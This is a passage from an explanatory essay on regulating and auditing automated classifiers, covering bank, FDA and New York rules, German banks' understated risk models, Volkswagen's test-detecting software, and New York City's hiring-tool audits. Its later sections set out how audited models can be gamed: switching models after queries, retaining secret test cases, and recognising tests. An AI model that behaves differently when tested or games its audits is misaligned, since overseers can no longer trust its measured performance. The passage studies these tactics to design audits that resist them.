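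The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires all but the smallest platforms to report at least once a year on their moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. The act itself does not define the rate of error, so a platform could publish the share of its removals that it later reversed and leave out harmful posts that its software never flagged.

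### Four questions about the proxy

Whether these documents protect against over-optimisation depends on what they require institutions to record and check. The table compares the four that deal most closely with building and testing a classifier.

| | US bank regulators | New York | FDA | CIOMS group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the proxy, and why? | Document the main design choices | Document assumptions and thresholds | Explain the labels and the choice of evaluation method | Define the reference labels and weigh the costs of errors |
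| How often did developers use the test set? | No requirement | No requirement | Justify any overlap with development data | Fix the design before first use |
| What happens to unreported cases? | No specific check | No specific check | Recall is one of several suggested measures | Review "non-serious" cases after misses |
| Does the measure still track the purpose? | Compare results with the model's objectives | Keep analysing rules and thresholds | Monitor whether the model stays fit for use | Revise performance criteria if needed |

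The bank regulators, New York and the FDA all want records of a system's design, but none specifically asks who chose the proxy or which alternatives they rejected. A bank could satisfy a request for documentation by writing "we used past filings as labels". An examiner would learn more from a record showing that the developers considered asking investigators to label a random sample but decided it cost too much.

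The FDA advises that test data "should not be shown to the algorithm during training". A team could follow this literally and still score thirty versions on the same test data and keep the best. A candid company would disclose this reuse as overlap, but the FDA does not ask how many times the company ran the test. The CIOMS rule is stricter because it forbids using the test to choose between designs.

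An examiner needs a log of every test run to tell whether the winning score came from one attempt or fifty, and so to judge how much selection inflated it.

Outcomes analysis under the bank guidance "compares model outputs to corresponding real-world outcomes". A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid a loan, but it usually learns nothing about accounts that nobody flagged unless it investigates a sample of them. Neither the federal guidance nor Part 504 specifically requires it to do so.

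The FDA lists recall and negative predictive value among possible measures. Negative predictive value is the share of "do not report" decisions that are correct, so when reportable cases are rare it can be very high even if the classifier misses many of them. The FDA's request for confidence intervals on all performance estimates is more useful, because a company that measured recall on only 12 reportable cases would have to show how uncertain its figure was.

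The CIOMS group warns that checking a random sample of the cases a model has flagged gives a good estimate of precision but cannot be used to estimate recall. It also recommends examining individual false negatives, since a miss that any expert would have caught suggests a different fault from one that experts would disagree about.

Under the bank guidance, performance is judged "relative to model objectives and business use". If a bank defines the objective as agreement with its analysts, a classifier that copies their mistakes will meet it. Part 504 requires continuing analysis of rules and thresholds, which could reveal that they are out of date. Neither requires the bank to find out whether investigators can use its reports, although the law requires the reports for that purpose.

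The CIOMS group goes furthest in questioning the measure itself. One of its examples is software that looks for safety signals, the early signs that a medicine may cause a harm not yet linked to it. The group recommends testing this software on signals from the past rather than on well-known side effects. Labels for well-known side effects are easy to find, but reports of them follow different patterns from reports of new ones, so past signals are a closer proxy for what the software is meant to detect.

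### Flexible guidance or firm rules?

Supporters of flexible guidance, such as Harker (2026) in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argue that examiners can already ask the right questions without new rules. Flexibility also helps because AI changes quickly, and a test that suits an image scanner may be useless for a model that writes reports. New York's abandoned ban on tuning shows how easily a firm rule can forbid a useful change. If a rule specifies a passing score, institutions may also start optimising for that score, which the next section discusses.

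Critics say the federal regulators left a gap. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models was slowing careful use of them. But it objects that the regulators removed the old framework without replacing it for generative and agentic AI, even though examiners will still expect banks to explain how they test these systems. The OCC's later framework answers part of this criticism. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks remain responsible for the risks whether or not regulators can produce definitive guidance.

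Some officials want firmer oversight. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had placed agentic AI outside their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. That dispute matters because flexible guidance relies on examiners being able to object when a bank uses its freedom badly.

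Examiners have meanwhile begun to act without new rules. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators were asking about AI during routine bank examinations. In September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them far below the $30 billion level at which the federal guidance is most relevant.

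The best argument for a firm rule on reporting classifiers is that banks otherwise have an incentive not to look for missed reports. A bank that voluntarily investigates a sample of unflagged accounts may find reports it should have filed, and so create evidence against itself that it would not have if it never looked. Flexible guidance leaves this choice to the bank, while a duty to sample would put all banks in the same position. Regulators could make the duty easier to accept by promising leniency for misses that a bank finds and reports itself.

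Such a rule could require only a log of test runs and expert review of a random sample of unreported cases, without specifying the software, the measure or a passing score. Reviewing 3,000 cases a month at three minutes each would take the complaints company about 150 hours, roughly one full-time job. That would be too much work for a small bank, and its own sample might contain no missed cases for years. Regulators could instead let small banks that use the same vendor's classifier each label a few hundred cases and pool the results.

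## Can an audit be trusted once passing it is the aim?

An audit result is itself a proxy. Once a company needs a good result to sell or use a classifier, it has a reason to improve the result whether or not the classifier gets better. The best measurements of this effect come from banking, because loans eventually show whether a bank's risk estimates were right.

### German banks and their risk models

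Banks have to fund part of each loan with their shareholders' money, called capital, so they can absorb losses. The Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models to work out how much capital a loan needed. The model estimated the probability that the borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and banks had to validate it every year.

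*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the results using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on the bank's own estimates and others still under the old, fixed requirements. The banks reported default estimates for both kinds of loan.

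| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Capital depends on the estimate | Capital does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate the banks estimated | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actual default rate | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Where the estimates affected capital, they were about a third too low. Where they did not, they were about a fifth too high.

Because the two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrower, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, when only one bank's capital depended on its estimate. Both banks were estimating the same probability, but the bank whose capital depended on its estimate gave a figure 22% to 29% lower.

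The gap was also widest where a low estimate saved the most. Among the quarter of loans that looked safest, the banks estimated a default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. For the same borrower, banks with little spare capital gave lower estimates than better-funded banks. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

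The models with the low estimates were slightly better than the others at identifying which borrowers would default. A supervisor who tested only how well the models ranked borrowers would have found nothing wrong.

### Rival explanations

Behn and colleagues think the banks "optimized" their capital requirements, but they consider several other explanations. One is a winner's curse, in which the bank with the most optimistic model offers the best terms and wins the loan. Risk estimates on new loans would then be too low without anyone intending it. They can't rule this out, but they note that the banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests the banks knew the real risk. This evidence is thinner than the rest because interest rates were available for only about 4% of the observations.

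Estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when a portfolio moved to the new rules, which fits poorly with the idea that banks instead pushed for early approval of their most optimistic models. The problem was mainly in new loans. By 2010, estimates were too low by about one percentage point more for loans granted in the year after the reform than for loans granted in the year before. Capital requirements matched losses even less well under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion, which is evidence against a third explanation, that rigid rules stopped banks from correcting their models.

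Supervisors may have missed the gap because they assessed hundreds of models one at a time. Suppose a supervisor checks one portfolio of 500 loans for a year. About 9 should default at the reported rate, and about 13 at the actual rate. If the supervisor challenges a model only when there was less than a 5% chance of seeing that many defaults or more at the reported rate, a challenge requires 15 or more defaults. A portfolio with the actual rate would have fewer than 15 about two times in three. Supervisors also had no data on interest rates. Behn and colleagues say their results are consistent with regulators being too close to the banks, but they offer no direct evidence of it.

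### Cheating on a test and drifting towards it

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust during normal driving.

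Volkswagen's software contained instructions for detecting the test, so reading the code could prove intent. There was no such proof in the German banks' behaviour, and Behn and colleagues say they are not suggesting outright fraud. A loan officer who gives a little less weight to doubts about a firm's management may not think of it as manipulation. A team that keeps whichever classifier scores best on the kind of case an auditor favours can also drift towards the test without anyone deciding to cheat. Penalties for fraud may deter a company from writing test-detecting software but will do little to prevent unintentional drift. Comparing test results with performance in ordinary use can reveal both deliberate cheating and drift.

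### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using some automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them:

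impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, so the ratio for women is 0.98. It selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them the lowest ratio in the example, 0.79. Selecting one more would raise that ratio to 0.90. The law sets no passing mark, but US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, so employers have a reason to stay above that level.

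Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in late 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or has no tool that needs one. Of 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Employers may have had fair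 tools or published only favourable results. Fines start at up to $500 and rise to at most $1,500 per violation, while publishing a bad ratio could help someone sue.

The city's own checks were weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem among 32 companies, and the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that it had missed, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires and so benefits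 from stricter enforcement, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

### A good ratio from an unfair tool

Even an honest audit can give a misleading ratio. Under the city's rules, an audit of a tool that scores applicants compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. For example, a tool might score 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and staff might interview only the 200 highest scorers.

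| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median (in the audit) | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |
| Get an interview (not in the audit) | 150 | 50 | 0.33 |

The published ratio is well above 0.8, but women are only a third as likely as men to get an interview. Even equal interview rates would not show that the tool treats women fairly. If it ranked men by ability and women at random, the ratio could be 1 while most of the best-qualified women were rejected. Similarly, a bank's classifier could flag the same share of accounts at every branch and still miss most of the money laundering.

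In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 audits published by November 2024 and found more ways for the ratio to mislead. In 83% of the audits, the ratios left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. If all the missing applicants had belonged to whichever group a ratio described, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under a less extreme assumption, the figure was 28%. Some auditors had no real applicants to study, so they invented applicants and gave them random scores, which don't show how the tool treats people.

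More than half of the audits (53%) included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with only nine of the 386 ratios being low, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if any one of them is low.

### What an auditor can learn from queries

An auditor with black-box access can only submit cases and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's weights and internal activity, and lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, training data and documents, as well as the results of the company's own tests.

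For the invented complaints company, the access an auditor needs depends on the question:

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the classifier miss an injury described in everyday words? | Queries |
| Does adding a reassuring phrase change its decision? | Queries |
| How many reportable complaints did it miss last year? | Logs of live decisions and the unreported complaints |
| Is the version in the audit the version in use? | Logs and access to the live system |
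| Did developers treat unreviewed complaints as harmless? | Training data and labels |
| Did they test one version or fifty? | Development history |

Querying a system with test cases is a good way to find individual faults. But the auditor can't tell how common those faults are in live use unless the test cases resemble the live ones, and checking that requires live data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that Local Law 144's rules let the auditor work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Auditors have had difficulty getting the data they need, according to interviews that Gerchick and colleagues cite.

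Companies have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. A bank's logs contain private customer data, and a leaked classifier would help money launderers evade it. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep these risks small. For example, an auditor could work on the bank's premises and take away only the results.

### Manipulation-proof audits

A company can also change its model after the audit. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) examines how an auditor can choose queries so that the result stays valid despite such a change. It studies demographic parity, the difference between two groups' selection rates.

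Suppose the auditor knows that the company's model belongs to some set of possible models. After the queries, let *V* be the models in that set that would have given exactly the same answers, and let μ(*h*) be the true difference in selection rates under model *h*. An estimate *m* is manipulation-proof to within ε if

|μ(*h*) − *m*| ≤ ε for every *h* in *V*

The company can then switch to any model that agrees with its earlier answers, and the estimate will still be right to within ε.

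This works well for simple models. If a tool accepts everyone above a single cut-off on a scale from 0 to 100, an auditor can find the cut-off in seven queries by repeatedly halving the range. Any later change to the cut-off would contradict one of the answers.

Choosing audit queries carefully does not help when a company's models are very flexible. Suppose half of 10,000 applicants are women, and an auditor queries 250 women and 250 men and finds that the tool selects 40% of each. The company then switches to a model that gives the same answers for those 500 people but rejects all the other women. The audit still shows no difference, yet the tool now selects 40% of men and 2% of women. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that if a company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing queries does better than choosing them at random. Many modern classifiers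 can fit almost any data.

Newer work has mostly made the limits more precise. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies lower bounds on how much a company can still manipulate when an auditor can check only a limited number of cases. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a provider can manipulate the standard procedure, in which an auditor collects a set of cases and queries the model on them. An audit can take many queries even when the company is honest. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a minimum number of queries needed to predict how a model compares members of different groups. For complex enough models, halving the allowed error roughly doubles one part of that minimum.

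The theory is also less helpful for reporting classifiers than for hiring tools. An auditor can calculate selection rates from the tool's answers alone, but recall also depends on which cases were truly reportable. Yan and Zhang leave measures like recall as an open question. Having experts label cases would still be the main expense.

### Making an audit harder to game

Secret tests stop a company from tuning its classifier to known cases, but only while they stay secret. Suppose a regulator has 5,000 labelled complaints and draws 500 at random for each audit. A company that keeps a copy of every case it receives will have about 41% of the collection after five audits. If its classifier gets all of those right and has a recall of 75% on new cases, its measured recall on the sixth audit will be about 85%. The regulator can prevent this by retiring each case after one use, but it will then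 have to label more cases.

An audit is harder to game if it samples live decisions at random. At the end of each month, an auditor could draw 3,000 complaints at random from those the company had already decided not to report. The classifier can't treat the audited cases differently, because nobody has chosen them when it makes its decisions. Switching models afterwards doesn't help the company either, because the decisions are already on record.

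The audit's weak point is the complaint log, because the company could leave awkward complaints out of it, as the police departments in Campbell's account did with unsolved crimes. The company could send the regulator a hash of each day's log so that later changes can be detected. The auditor could also take complaints that customers or doctors sent directly to the regulator and check that each one appears in the log.

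**Independent appointment** of auditors removes their reason to please the company they audit. New York's law bars auditors who have a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor, but employers still choose and pay their auditors. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool, though employers may not have published the failures.

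The best evidence that it matters who appoints an auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than auditors whom the factories chose and paid, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

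Later outcomes provide a check that the company does not control. A regulator could take a list of people convicted of money laundering this year and ask each bank how its classifier had scored their accounts three years earlier. The regulator should leave out cases that began with the bank's own report, since the classifier would look good on those automatically. This check is slow and covers only crimes that somebody caught.

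Regulators can also reduce the reward for a flattering result. The Basel III reforms set a minimum for banks' default estimates and limit how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement below the standard one. Behn and colleagues support such limits. They doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too.

### Are secret tests fair?

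A regulator can keep the test cases secret and still let companies prepare, by publishing the standard, the kinds of case in the test and the weight it gives to each kind of error. Schools do the same with exam papers. Companies may object that they cannot prepare for a test they have not seen, and they would be right if the standard were also secret. A bank can't follow a definition of "suspicious" that nobody has told it, and a hidden passing score would make arbitrary enforcement easy.

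The objection is harder to answer when experts disagree about a case, because a company could fail for siding with the wrong expert. The regulator could leave contested cases out of the score, publish every retired case with the verdict and the reasons for it, and let companies challenge verdicts. Publication would also help small firms and newcomers, who would otherwise know less about the test than a large bank that had taken it five times.

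A test with few reportable cases can also produce a bad score by chance, so a poor first result should lead to a larger audit before any fine.
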